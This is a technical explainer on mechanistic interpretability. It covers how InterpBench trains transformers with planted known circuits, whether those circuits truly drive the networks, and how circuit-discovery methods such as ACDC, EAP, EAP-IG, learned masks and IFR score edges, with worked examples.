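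Gupta and colleagues base the layout of each model they train on the compiled network. Tracr networks usually have one or two heads per layer, but the new ones have up to four, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. They halve the size of each head. The residual stream is as wide as the head size times the number of heads, and the MLP blocks are four times as wide as the stream. They map each compiled MLP block to the MLP block in the same layer of the new network, and each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in that layer. With four heads in each of its two layers, the `frac_prevs` network would have ten nodes, including the two that the program needs and eight that should not affect the output.

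The alignment is no finer than whole heads. Training does not control whether information enters a head through its query, key or value input, so the answer key cannot distinguish these inputs. Training also intervenes only on nodes, not on individual edges. The list of correct edges comes from the program's graph. This assumes that a network whose nodes behave like the program's variables also connects them in the same way.

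The training data for each task consist of 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, with a validation set a fifth of that size. The loss is cross-entropy for categories and mean squared error for numbers. The IIT and behaviour losses always have a weight of 1, while the weight of the strictness loss ranges from 0.4 to 10. Nine of the 16 main models used 0.4, and only `frac_prevs` needed 10. In a trial on four tasks, a strictness weight of 0.5 worked best on average. Lower values reduced SIIA and higher ones reduced IIA, so there is some trade-off between making the right nodes matter and making the others irrelevant. How much the weight and the random seed mattered varied a good deal from task to task.

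Gupta and colleagues trained each of the main models until both IIA and SIIA reached 100% on the validation set. This usually took one to eight hours on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. For the later models, they tried longer training, up to 3,000 passes through the data, and accepted some results slightly below 100%. For example, a model that counts how often each token occurs ended with an IIA of 99.92% and an SIIA of 99.62%.

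The resulting weights are no longer mostly zero, and their distribution resembles that of an ordinarily trained network. But Gupta and colleagues say that a model with only one task has too few features to show superposition, so in this respect the trained networks are no more realistic than the compiled ones.

SIIT does not seem to work for every program. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, wanted more planted circuits to train a graph neural network to predict circuits, because InterpBench had too few distinct examples. They applied SIIT to 30 candidate programs from TracrBench, and only 8 passed their reconstruction check.

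### Planting the IOI circuit

The algorithm does not have to be a RASP program. For the remaining InterpBench model, Gupta and colleagues wrote a much simplified version of the IOI circuit by hand, with three heads instead of 26. The first finds a repeated token and outputs the position where it first occurred, or −1 if nothing repeats. The second copies the token from that position. The third raises the logits of all names except the copied one. In the sentence about Mary and John, the first two heads pick out "John", so the third favours "Mary". The circuit has no backup heads and no heads that lower the logit of the right answer.

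The network has 6 layers, each with 4 heads of 16 dimensions, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Each of the three nodes corresponds to an entire layer, which is a coarser alignment than in the other models, so training doesn't determine which heads in the layer perform that node's computation. The IIT and strictness losses apply only to the last token of the sentence, where the name should come, and count ten times as much as the ordinary cross-entropy loss on all the other tokens.

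MIB's scores for ordinary language models have no fixed best or worst value, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a transformer to contain a known circuit, which let them check directly which edges a method gets right. They used the simplified IOI circuit from InterpBench and a network of exactly the same dimensions, and trained the network to predict the indirect object in MIB's IOI sentences.

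Mueller and colleagues searched for the best loss weights, and the final model took 70 hours to train on an H100, even though the network is small. The InterpBench models took a working day or less on a far less powerful card. Mueller and colleagues write that they used the "three-losses variant" of SIIT, which could describe either version of the algorithm, so it is unclear whether they tested this model for backups during training. MIB has only this one planted circuit, so its comparison against a known answer relies on one small model and one task.

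All of these networks are simpler test cases than ordinary language models because each performs only one task, and no other task uses its components. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) address this in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* by planting several circuits in each network. "Polysemantic" refers to components that serve more than one purpose. Gupta and colleagues took the idea of summing the three losses from this paper, and they suggest networks with many circuits as one way to make InterpBench more realistic.

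## Whether the planted circuit is the one the network uses

Using a planted circuit as an answer key assumes that the listed nodes carry out the computation and that nothing else in the network does. SIIT trains networks towards both conditions, but it uses only sampled inputs and intervenes only on nodes, whereas benchmarks score methods on edges. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested the trained networks by patching nodes in several ways and measuring the effect on the output.

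### Patching every node

Their main measure is the node effect. Make an interchange intervention on node V and check whether the output still equals y_b, the correct answer for the base input:

effect of V = 1 if IntInv(L, b, s, V) ≠ y_b, and 0 otherwise

This is the share of swaps that change the answer, averaged over many pairs. For the models that output numbers, a change counts if it is 0.05 or more.

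Node effect misses any change that leaves the top answer in place. For the tasks with categorical outputs there is a second measure, the normalized KL divergence:

d = [ KL(patched output, y_b) − KL(L(b), y_b) ] / [ KL(L(s), y_b) − KL(L(b), y_b) ]

The numerator is how much the patch increases the network's distance from the correct answer. The denominator is how much running the network on the source input increases that distance. Suppose the distance is 0.1 with no patch, 2.1 on the source input and 1.1 with the patch. Then d is 0.5, so patching this one node increases the distance half as much as replacing the whole input.

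Gupta and colleagues compared Tracr's compiled networks, the SIIT networks, and networks trained with the strictness weight set to zero, which is plain IIT. Nodes outside the circuit consistently had large effects in the IIT networks, as the 3x + 2 example suggests, but almost none in the SIIT networks. The KL measure also separates nodes inside the circuit from those outside it in the SIIT networks, though with more spread, because training rewarded correct answers rather than particular probabilities.

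They then repeated the test on the SIIT networks with mean and zero ablation. Training used only interchange interventions, so this checks whether the circuit depends on the kind of patch. The table shows node effects for six of the 16 main models. Each cell gives the range of effects for nodes in the circuit, followed by the largest effect of any node outside it.

| Task | Interchange | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
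|---|---|---|---|
| Label tokens by emoji | 1.00; 0.00 | 0.31; 0.00 | 0.29; 0.00 |
| Detect spam keywords | 1.00; 0.00 | 0.22; 0.00 | 0.00; 0.10 |
| Extract unique tokens | 0.13–1.00; 0.04 | 0.11–0.31; 0.04 | 0.00–0.82; 0.11 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1.00; 0.09 | 0.71–0.80; 0.09 | 0.72–0.97; 0.43 |
| Share of open minus closed tokens | 0.71–0.99; 0.00 | 0.61–0.76; 0.00 | 0.82–0.98; 1.00 |
| Return the input unchanged | 0.00–1.00; 0.01 | 0.00–0.79; 0.01 | 0.35; 0.00 |

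Interchange and mean ablation separate nodes in the circuit from nodes outside it very cleanly, except in the last row. One node in that circuit has no effect when swapped, which puts it below some nodes outside the circuit. Presumably the compiled program contains a step that makes no difference to its output. The network can match the program perfectly on such a step, but no localization method that works by swapping activations could find it, and its absence would still count as a miss against the answer key.

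### The zero-ablation anomaly

Under zero ablation, however, eight of the 16 models have at least one node outside the circuit that changes some answers when zeroed. The worst case is the model that compares open and closed tokens, where half of the outside nodes change the output at least 75% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, or that the result may come from zero ablation, which is widely considered unreliable. The spam model is good evidence for the second explanation. Swapping the circuit's node in that model changes every answer, an effect of 1.00, yet zeroing it changes none. Because zero ablation misses a node that matters this much, it is weak evidence against the other nodes.

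The most likely mechanism is that the node contributes a constant, which the strictness loss allows. Later components can come to rely on that constant, and zeroing the node removes it. Something similar happens in Qwen3-0.6B, a small, ordinary language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes 12 of its neurons that seem to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cuts the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions has almost no effect, because the values typically deviate by only 0.12 from an average whose typical size is 2.53. If ordinary models use constants in this way, planted models that do so are not unusual.

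To see how large the constants in the planted networks are, Gupta and colleagues recorded the norm of each node's activation. They also used the logit lens, which reads a node's output as if it were the network's final output, to see how closely each node tracked the answer. Most of the nodes outside the planted circuit with a high zero-ablation effect had small norms that varied little. One example is a head in the last layer of the `frac_prevs` model, with a zero-ablation effect of 0.42 and a norm of 1.51 ± 0.55. The researchers say they do not understand some other nodes, such as the last MLP block in a model that counts words by length, which has an effect of 0.11 and a normalized norm of 1.33 ± 0.55.

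In both examples the spread is more than a third of the average, which is a lot for something constant. This may be because these nodes write a different vector at each position but the same one for every input. Swaps would never reveal this because they exchange activations position by position. The published figures don't show whether this explanation is correct.

A more troubling result concerns all the outside nodes together. When Gupta and colleagues ablated every node outside the circuit at once in the 16 main models, many models lost much of their accuracy:

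| Task | All outside nodes at their mean | All outside nodes at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Label tokens by emoji | 100% | 100% |
| Detect spam keywords | 100% | 99.5% |
| Extract unique tokens | 88.9% | 54.4% |
| Return the input unchanged | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Share of open minus closed tokens | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| `frac_prevs` | 0% | 13.1% |

Gupta and colleagues point out that models with numerical outputs fail easily under a tolerance of 0.05. The tolerance explains only part of the result for `frac_prevs`. When the nodes outside the circuit are set to their means, 28.9% of outputs are within 0.1 of the original and 84.1% are within 0.25. The correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is large. Gupta and colleagues also say that ablating many nodes at once can push activations outside their usual range, which is true of any model.

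I doubt that this explanation is complete. If a node's output is constant, replacing it with its mean changes nothing, however many nodes are replaced. A drop under joint mean ablation therefore suggests that some nodes outside the circuit vary with the input, unless the averages were also taken across positions and so blurred vectors that depend on position. The variation may be too small to change an answer until the effects of several nodes add up. Or the nodes may compensate for one another, which the training of these 16 models could not have prevented because it patched only one node at a time. Replacing all the outside nodes together with their values from a single other input would distinguish these possibilities better than either ablation in the table. Until someone does that, the evidence that each outside node is irrelevant on its own is much stronger than the evidence that they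 are irrelevant as a group.

### From nodes to edges

The argument below, about how far correct nodes guarantee correct edges, follows from the definition of the training losses. Nobody has reported it as an experimental result.

Take a program that is a simple chain: A reads the input, B reads A, C reads B, and the output is C. In a transformer, C can also read A directly, because A's contribution stays in the residual stream. Let the program compute 2x + 1, with A = x, B = 2A and C = B + 1, and suppose the trained network instead has

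A = x, B = 2A, C = B/2 + A + 1.

The network gives the correct output on every input, but it has an extra edge from A to C. Swapping A does not expose this edge, because the network recomputes B from the new A and the two values stay consistent. If B is swapped instead, with a base of 1 and a source of 4, C receives 8 from B and 1 from A and outputs 6 where the program gives 9, which exposes the edge. The IIT loss penalizes this difference.

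This argument works for any extra edge from A to C, as long as C reads only A and B. Patching that edge gives C the source's A and the base's B. C receives the same pair when B is patched with the base and source inputs exchanged. If the loss is zero on all input pairs, C's output depends only on B, so patching the edge changes nothing. The argument also covers circuits with a single node, where the possible extra edge runs straight from the embedding to the output. Many of the InterpBench circuits probably have only one node, so extra edges are unlikely to be a problem for them.

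In longer circuits, C can also read the embedding, and then the guarantee fails. Suppose the task is to copy a colour and that A, B and C should each pass it on. In the network, however, C copies whichever of A and B differs from the embedding (if neither does, all three agree anyway). The base input is red and the source is blue:

| Patched | C receives from the embedding | From A | From B | Network's output | Program's output |
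|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | red | red | red | red | red |
| Node A | red | blue | blue | blue | blue |
| Node B | red | red | blue | blue | blue |
| Only the edge from A to C | red | blue | red | blue | red |

The network passes on the first three rows, and it also passes if C is swapped. Training never produces the fourth row, because it swaps one variable at a time, and B changes whenever A does. But a localization method that patches edges would correctly find that the edge from A to C matters, and the benchmark would count that edge as a false positive.

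The answer key can also list an edge that the network doesn't have. Suppose B copies the embedding instead of copying A, and C follows the same rule as before. When A is swapped, C receives red, blue and red, and the output is still blue, as it should be. The network passes every node test even though B ignores A, so the benchmark would penalize a method for correctly leaving out the edge from A to B.

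Training could rule out both networks by setting two variables at once, with A taken from the source and B held at its base value. The program would still output red, while both networks would output blue. Gradient descent may seldom arrive at a rule this odd, and nothing in the published results suggests that it has, but the losses don't penalize it.

Other extra edges can survive because a node outside the circuit feeds a constant into a planted node, or receives information that nothing downstream uses. Patching either kind of edge with a counterfactual value does not change the output, so methods based on interchange interventions have no basis for selecting it. A method that uses zero ablation may well select the edge carrying the constant, which the benchmark will count as a false positive. Ambiguity between a head's query, key and value inputs causes less trouble because Gupta and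 colleagues merge the three before scoring, treating the whole head as selected if a method selects any of them.

### Resemblance to ordinarily trained networks

Knowing the correct circuit is of limited use if the network is too artificial, which was the complaint about compiled networks. Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their networks were in two ways, both times comparing them with networks they had trained on the same tasks by ordinary supervised learning.

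They compared histograms of the network weights for `frac_prevs`. In the other check, they ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, replaced the nodes it rejected with their means, and recorded the accuracy at each threshold. Two networks that respond similarly to circuit discovery should lose accuracy at similar thresholds, which would give a high correlation.

| Network, compared with an ordinarily trained one | Divergence between weight histograms, `frac_prevs` | Correlation of accuracy after pruning, average of five tasks |
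|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The SIIT networks are clearly closer to ordinarily trained networks than the Tracr networks are. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the correlation was again consistently higher for SIIT than for Tracr. The IIT networks are slightly closer still, perhaps because their training doesn't restrict the nodes outside the circuit. However, Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between IIT and SIIT too small to support a claim.

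Both measures are rather weak. A histogram records how common each weight value is but not where the weights sit, so randomly shuffling a matrix would destroy whatever it computed and leave its histogram unchanged. The correlation is weak evidence because accuracy tends to fall in any network as ACDC prunes more of it, so even quite different networks will correlate to some extent, as with Tracr's 0.57. To keep the number of edges equal, the comparison also used SIIT networks with the same architecture as the compiled ones, rather than the released models, which have extra heads. The released models also have unusually small gradients, which neither measure captures.

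Node effects distinguish the planted IOI circuit from the rest of its network more clearly than they do the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Gupta and colleagues measured node effects in GPT-2 Small on 10,000 IOI sentences. Nodes in the circuit had an average effect of 0.028, against 0.009 for the rest, and some nodes outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. This comparison excludes the first MLP block, which has an effect of 0.999 but which Wang and colleagues did not study. In the planted IOI model, circuit nodes range from 0.48 to 1.00 and no other node exceeds 0.001. Part of the contrast may come from planting each step in an entire layer. But swapping almost any single node in GPT-2 Small leaves the answer intact, probably because the computation is spread across many heads, and tuning a method on planted circuits doesn't expose it to this.

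### Planting 30 more programs

The published models are the ones whose training worked, so we can learn little from them about how often SIIT succeeds. Some evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who tried to plant 30 TracrBench programs and kept only 8. One program did not compile within the time limit. They reloaded each of the other 29 networks from its saved weights and checked whether it reproduced the program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and 21 failed.

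The check tests only whether the network does the task, not which circuit it uses. A 72% failure rate is high for a procedure whose published models nearly all have 100% accuracy. Tan and colleagues do not explain the failures. InterpBench already included 59 TracrBench programs, and the new candidates may have been the harder ones that remained, so I would not take 8 in 29 as SIIT's general success rate. The low rate does suggest that the existing collection leans towards programs that are easy to plant. The condition Tan and colleagues describe for keeping a network was behavioural, so there is less evidence that the 8 additions use their planted circuits than there is for the original models, for which Gupta and colleagues report IIA and SIIA.

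While sorting models for their own experiment, Tan and colleagues also found that one released InterpBench model was defective. They set aside another 48 as duplicates because, once the query, key and value inputs are merged, these models have the same circuits as 8 they kept. The benchmark's 86 models therefore contain far fewer than 86 distinct circuits.

### When several circuits fit

Even a correct planted circuit may not be the only correct description of its network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found several perfect circuits within individual networks that were small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The search found 85 subnetworks that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. The paper also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match their variables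 to neurons with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

That result applies to planted circuits because a perfect IIA is one of the two targets SIIT trains for. A perfect IIA shows that the network implements the chosen algorithm in the chosen place, but the same network may also pass the test for another algorithm or place. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The problem was smaller when a network had to compute several functions at once, at least up to four. InterpBench models do one task each, which is the less favourable condition.

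SIIT's other training target, the strictness loss, considerably reduces the number of candidate circuits. The XOR study suggests that an explanation must also account for the components it leaves out, and the strictness loss more or less enforces this standard. In the emoji model, swapping the planted node changes the answer every time, even with the rest of the network intact. A circuit that omits this node therefore cannot reproduce the full network's answers when the node holds only its counterfactual value. Swapping any other node individually has no effect. Under interchange interventions, this leaves one minimal set of nodes, apart from the doubt about joint effects. The answer could differ under zero ablation, which is closer to the XOR study's method of running subnetworks with everything else removed.

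Where a planted node has a small effect, whether the circuit is unique depends on how much error one tolerates. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) says that a circuit implements a task if it keeps the model's performance to within a tolerance ε, and that the model's circuits are non-unique if two different ones do this. The non-uniqueness is strong if the two hardly overlap, where overlap is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the model that extracts unique tokens, the weakest planted node has an effect of 0.13. Leaving it out would keep 87% of answers right, so with a tolerance of 15 percentage points the smaller circuit would also qualify. The non-uniqueness would be mild, because the two circuits would overlap heavily.

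Planting a circuit establishes less about which edges the network uses than about which nodes, for the reasons given above, and nothing about what happens inside a node. If the whole program fits in one MLP block, the answer key identifies the block but not how it computes its output.

Language models seem to have the problem in its strong form. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* cites work by Chen and colleagues that found structurally different sparse circuits for the same task, including one in which no single edge is indispensable. The paper's own experiments use two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Patching 12 chosen neurons with their values from the first step usually makes the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). Testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 showed that two subsets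 with no neurons in common could often each do this alone. Among the questions where patching the full group flipped the answer, this was true of 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

SIIT is designed to remove such alternative routes during training. A planted benchmark can therefore show whether a method finds the route in a network that has only one, but it provides no correct answer for a network with several.

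## How the competing methods score edges

Most localization methods take a trained model, a set of inputs paired with counterfactual inputs, and a metric such as the logit difference. Most return a score for every edge, and a separate step builds a circuit from those scores. The methods differ in how they calculate an edge's contribution and in how often they must run the model to do so.

In the formulas below, a_u is the output of an earlier component u on the original input, a′_u is its output on the counterfactual input, a_v is the input of a later component v, and m is the metric.

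### Testing edges one at a time

Exact edge activation patching measures each contribution directly, with an interchange intervention on a single edge: only v receives a′_u in place of a_u. The effect is the resulting fall in the metric:

effect(u → v) = m(original run) − m(run with the edge patched)

A positive effect means the edge helps the model do the task. Researchers found the IOI circuit by hand using path patching, and edge patching is the case where the path is a single edge.

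The scores are exact, but each one needs its own forward pass. The number of passes therefore grows as the number of examples times the number of components (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). Scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sentences would take more than 32 million passes. Because of this, Syed, Rager and Conmy ran exact patching only on the four-layer docstring model (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, 2023). Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week. They report exact patching only for the two smallest of their four language models, and they used fewer examples for it than for the other methods.

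ACDC makes the same kind of intervention, but cumulatively. It starts with the full graph, patches one edge and checks the metric. If the metric stays within a chosen tolerance, the edge stays patched; otherwise ACDC restores it. It then moves on to the next edge, and the edges left unpatched at the end form the circuit. ACDC therefore tests each edge with the previously discarded edges still patched, whereas exact patching returns to the intact model every time.

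Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that ACDC needs one forward pass per candidate edge. At that rate, the number of passes grows with roughly the square of the number of nodes, although Syed and colleagues write that it grows exponentially. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge rather than ranking them, so researchers who want circuits of several sizes must repeat the search with different tolerances, as Tan and colleagues did with 16 values.

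### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all these runs with an estimate. It treats the metric as a straight line near the original activations and multiplies the change in an edge's value by the slope:

score(u → v) = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v, with the gradient taken on the original input

Suppose a head's output differs between the two runs by (2, −1), and the gradient at a later component's input is (0.3, 0.1). The score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower the metric by 0.5. Mueller and colleagues use this sign convention. Syed and colleagues, who introduced EAP, subtract in the other order, so a helpful edge has a negative score in their paper.

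EAP runs the model forward on both inputs and stores every component's output, then makes one backward pass from the metric on the original input. One backward pass is enough because v's input is a sum, and a small change to any term changes the sum by the same amount. All the edges into v therefore share one gradient. EAP then needs only one multiplication to score each edge, so the number of passes stays at three however many edges the graph has.

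EAP's linear approximation can be inaccurate. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores matched the exact ones only weakly, with an R² of 0.27. They concluded from the best-fit line's slope of 0.531 that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But scatter alone would produce such a slope, because two equally spread sets of scores with an R² of 0.27 give a slope of about 0.52. They have better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying edges. When they moved those edges gradually from the original value to the counterfactual one, the change in the metric leveled off, so a linear estimate from the starting point was too large. The additional cases they examined all involved edges that start at the embeddings, and they suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

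EAP also cannot use KL divergence from the full model as its metric, although ACDC did best with it on the hand-found circuits. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when nothing is ablated, so its gradient is zero there and EAP would give every edge a score of 0. Syed and colleagues used the task metrics instead.

They also suggest combining the two methods by using EAP to discard the least important edges with little compute, then running ACDC to search what remains. On the docstring task, this recovered the reference circuit better than EAP alone.

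Node attribution patching (NAP) applies the same idea to whole components. It multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient at that output:

score(u) = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_u

Since u influences the metric only through the components that read its output, this gradient is the sum of the gradients at those components. A node's NAP score therefore equals the sum of the EAP scores of its outgoing edges. A head that adds 2 to the metric through one edge and subtracts 2 through another would score 0 as a node, even though both edges matter. Mueller and colleagues ran NAP on single dimensions of each component's output, which they call neurons. They treat including a node as including all its outgoing edges, so a single whole component would have exceeded the limit for their smallest circuits and left those circuits empty.

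### When the gradient is flat

EAP can miss an edge completely. Suppose an edge carries the value a, and the metric is min(a, 1), which rises with a up to 1 and then stays there. On the original input a is 3, and on the counterfactual it is 0. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the metric is flat at a = 3, so its gradient there is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of 3 × 0 = 0.

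Something similar may happen in the planted networks, where Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until the models passed every intervention test. They suggest the small gradients as one reason plain EAP does badly on these networks.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) measures the slope at several points between the two values and takes the average. For an activation that is a on the original input and a′ on the counterfactual, the version with Z steps is

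score = (a − a′) · (1/Z) Σ ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken at a′ + (k/Z)(a − a′) for k = 1, …, Z

With five steps, the points in the example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, which gives an average of 0.2 and a score of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. More steps bring the score closer to the true effect:

| Steps | Points where the slope is 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
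| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 16 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 33 | 0.99 |

With one step the only point is the original activation, so EAP-IG is the same as EAP.

EAP-IG has two versions. EAP-IG-inputs mixes the embeddings of the two inputs and computes every later activation from the mixture, so all the activations change together. One forward and backward pass at each step gives the gradients for all edges. EAP-IG-activations instead sets internal activations to points between their two values, one layer at a time, so it needs a forward and backward pass for each step in each layer. With five steps in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, that is about 60 forward and backward passes rather than 5.

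The choice of five steps comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced the inputs version of EAP-IG and tested it with 2 to 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps were too few; on Greater-Than, for example, the resulting circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour. Circuits found with three or more steps were about equally good. This is surprising because integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the true integral.

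One explanation in the paper is that the scores don't need to be very accurate. EAP-IG's scores do not closely match those of exact patching, yet its circuits preserve the model's behaviour well. The example above suggests why. A score of 0.6 instead of 1 is a large error, but it is still far above 0, and localization depends mostly on the order of the edges. The paper also points out that integrated gradients usually start from an all-zero baseline, such as a black image. EAP-IG starts from a sentence similar to the input, so it presumably has a shorter distance to cover.

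Gupta and colleagues ran EAP-IG with ten steps. They credit the method to Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits, which Mueller and colleagues cite as the source of the activations version. So an "EAP-IG" result on InterpBench may not come from the same algorithm as an EAP-IG-inputs result in MIB.

Seth and colleagues also describe a variant, EAP-GP, that replaces the straight line between the two inputs with a path that adapts to the model's output. It takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps, but it can help where the straight path crosses flat regions.

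### Learning which edges to keep

Mask-based methods treat localization as a training problem. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge a dial α between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the original value gets through:

value sent from u to v = α a_u + (1 − α) a′_u

Gradient descent then adjusts all the dials together to minimize

KL divergence from the full model + λ × total size of the mask

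The KL term penalises changes in the model's behaviour, and the other term pushes each edge's mask value towards 0. These methods keep an edge if removing it disrupts the behaviour. Because training partly ablates many edges at once, they can respond to combinations of ablations that never occur when patching one edge at a time.

Subnetwork probing is the oldest of the mask methods in these comparisons. The original version masks nodes, so it cannot keep one of a node's outgoing edges and discard another. Gupta and colleagues also tested a version that masks each edge separately. They trained each mask for 3,000 epochs and varied λ to obtain circuits of different sizes, with a new training run for each value. Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, also learns a mask over edges.

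Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), by Li and Janson, learns a probability θ that each edge belongs to the circuit. On every training step, it draws the dial at random:

| Value of α | Probability | When θ = 0.5 | When θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original value) | θ − w/2 | 0.375 | 0.855 |
| 0 (ablated) | 1 − θ − w/2 | 0.375 | 0.055 |
| Anywhere between 0 and 1 | w = θ(1 − θ) | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The average value of α is always θ. α takes intermediate values most often for edges the method is still uncertain about, while an edge with θ near 0 or 1 is almost always fully off or fully on. After training, θ serves as the edge's score. Mueller and colleagues tried six values of λ between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁷ and chose 10⁻³. The main obstacle was memory. For the larger language models, UGS did not fit on an 80-gigabyte graphics card, even with one example at a time.

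### Following the information without a counterfactual

Information flow routes (IFR), a method by Ferrando and Voita, uses no counterfactual, no gradient and no task metric. It runs the model once and asks how much of v's input came from u. In the form that Mueller and colleagues adapted for edges, the raw score is

max( ‖a_v‖ − ‖a_u − a_v‖, 0 )

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is high when u's output is close to the whole of v's input. Dividing by the total over all components that write to v gives shares that add up to 1.

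Suppose an input a_v = (4, 2) is the sum of the outputs (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) from three earlier components. The size of a_v is 6, and its distances from the three outputs are 3, 4 and 5. Subtracting each distance from 6 gives raw scores of 3, 2 and 1, and dividing these by their total gives shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

IFR takes little compute, but it measures how much a component writes rather than whether the answer depends on it. A head that writes the same large vector on every input would get a large share, even though replacing its output with the one from a counterfactual input would change nothing. The shares also don't measure v's influence on the answer, because the shares of its incoming edges add up to 1 even if v has none.

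The table compares the costs for one input pair in GPT-2 Small, using the edge count and the five steps given above.

| Method | What it returns for each edge | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | Measured effect | 32,500 forward passes |
| ACDC | In or out | Up to 32,500 forward passes per tolerance |
| EAP | Estimated effect | 2 forward passes, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Estimated effect | 5 forward and backward passes |
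| EAP-IG-activations | Estimated effect | 60 forward and backward passes |
| Learned edge masks | Dial setting or probability | A training run over many inputs |
| IFR | Share of the receiver's input | 1 forward pass |

### Choosing the replacement value

All of these methods except IFR need a replacement value for a_u, which can come from a counterfactual sentence or another source. In EAP, for example, a′_u can be the component's mean output, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

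Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output on every input with one fixed vector, learned to damage the model's performance as little as possible. They prefer this to counterfactual values, which depend on the example, and to means, which can disrupt the model more than necessary. In the planted network for 3x + 2, node B always contributes 2, so optimal ablation would find the value 2 and leave the network's output unchanged, while zero ablation would change it.

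Li and Janson's procedure trains the mask and the replacement vectors together. This was impractical for Mueller and colleagues, so they learned the vectors first and then used them in EAP. They initialized each vector at its component's mean and trained it for up to 1,000 steps. Their "optimal ablation" results are therefore for EAP with a learned replacement value, not Li and Janson's full method. Even this version took too long to run on the larger models.

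### Edges that stand in for each other

Exact patching avoids the estimation errors caused by flat gradients, but it still gives misleading scores when edges are redundant, even though it measures each edge's effect correctly. Suppose two edges carry the values a and b, both 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, and the metric is max(a, b). Patching either edge alone leaves the metric at 1, because the other edge still carries a 1. Patching both lowers it to 0. Exact patching therefore gives each edge a score of 0 and misses both, although the model needs at least one of them to do the task.

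GPT-2 Small's name movers and their backup heads behave somewhat like this.

ACDC does better here, but it keeps only one of the two edges. Patching the first edge it reaches doesn't change the metric, so ACDC discards that edge. Patching the other edge then makes the metric collapse, so ACDC keeps it. Which edge ends up in the circuit depends on the search order. A learned mask will probably also keep only one, since keeping both raises the penalty without improving the behaviour. If an answer key lists both edges, these methods will score lower even though the circuits they find work.

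Tan and colleagues measure how far two edges depend on each other by comparing the effect of patching both with the sum of their separate effects. Write δ for the change in the metric after a patch, so that a fall is negative. The interaction between edges 1 and 2 is

I = δ(both) − δ(edge 1) − δ(edge 2)

The table shows three ways a metric could combine a and b, starting from a = b = 1 and patching to 0.

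| Metric | Patch a | Patch b | Patch both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| min(a, b), which needs both | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| max(a, b), which needs either | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Only in the first row do the separate scores predict what happens when both edges go.

Tan and colleagues then show where the interaction comes from when both edges enter the same component at the same token position. Let x be that component's input, let L(x) be the metric as a function of it, and let d₁ and d₂ be the changes that the two patches make. Then

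I = L(x + d₁ + d₂) − L(x + d₁) − L(x + d₂) + L(x)

For small changes, one can approximate each term with a constant, a slope and a curvature:

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g·d + ½ dᵀQd

Here g is the gradient and Q is the matrix of second derivatives, both at x. When the four terms are combined, the constants cancel. The slopes cancel too, because g·(d₁ + d₂) is exactly g·d₁ + g·d₂. The only part of the curvature that survives is the part that involves both changes:

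I ≈ d₁ᵀ Q d₂

The error is third order in the size of the changes. For larger changes, Tan and colleagues give an exact version that averages d₁ᵀQd₂ over all inputs between the unpatched input and the one with both patches.

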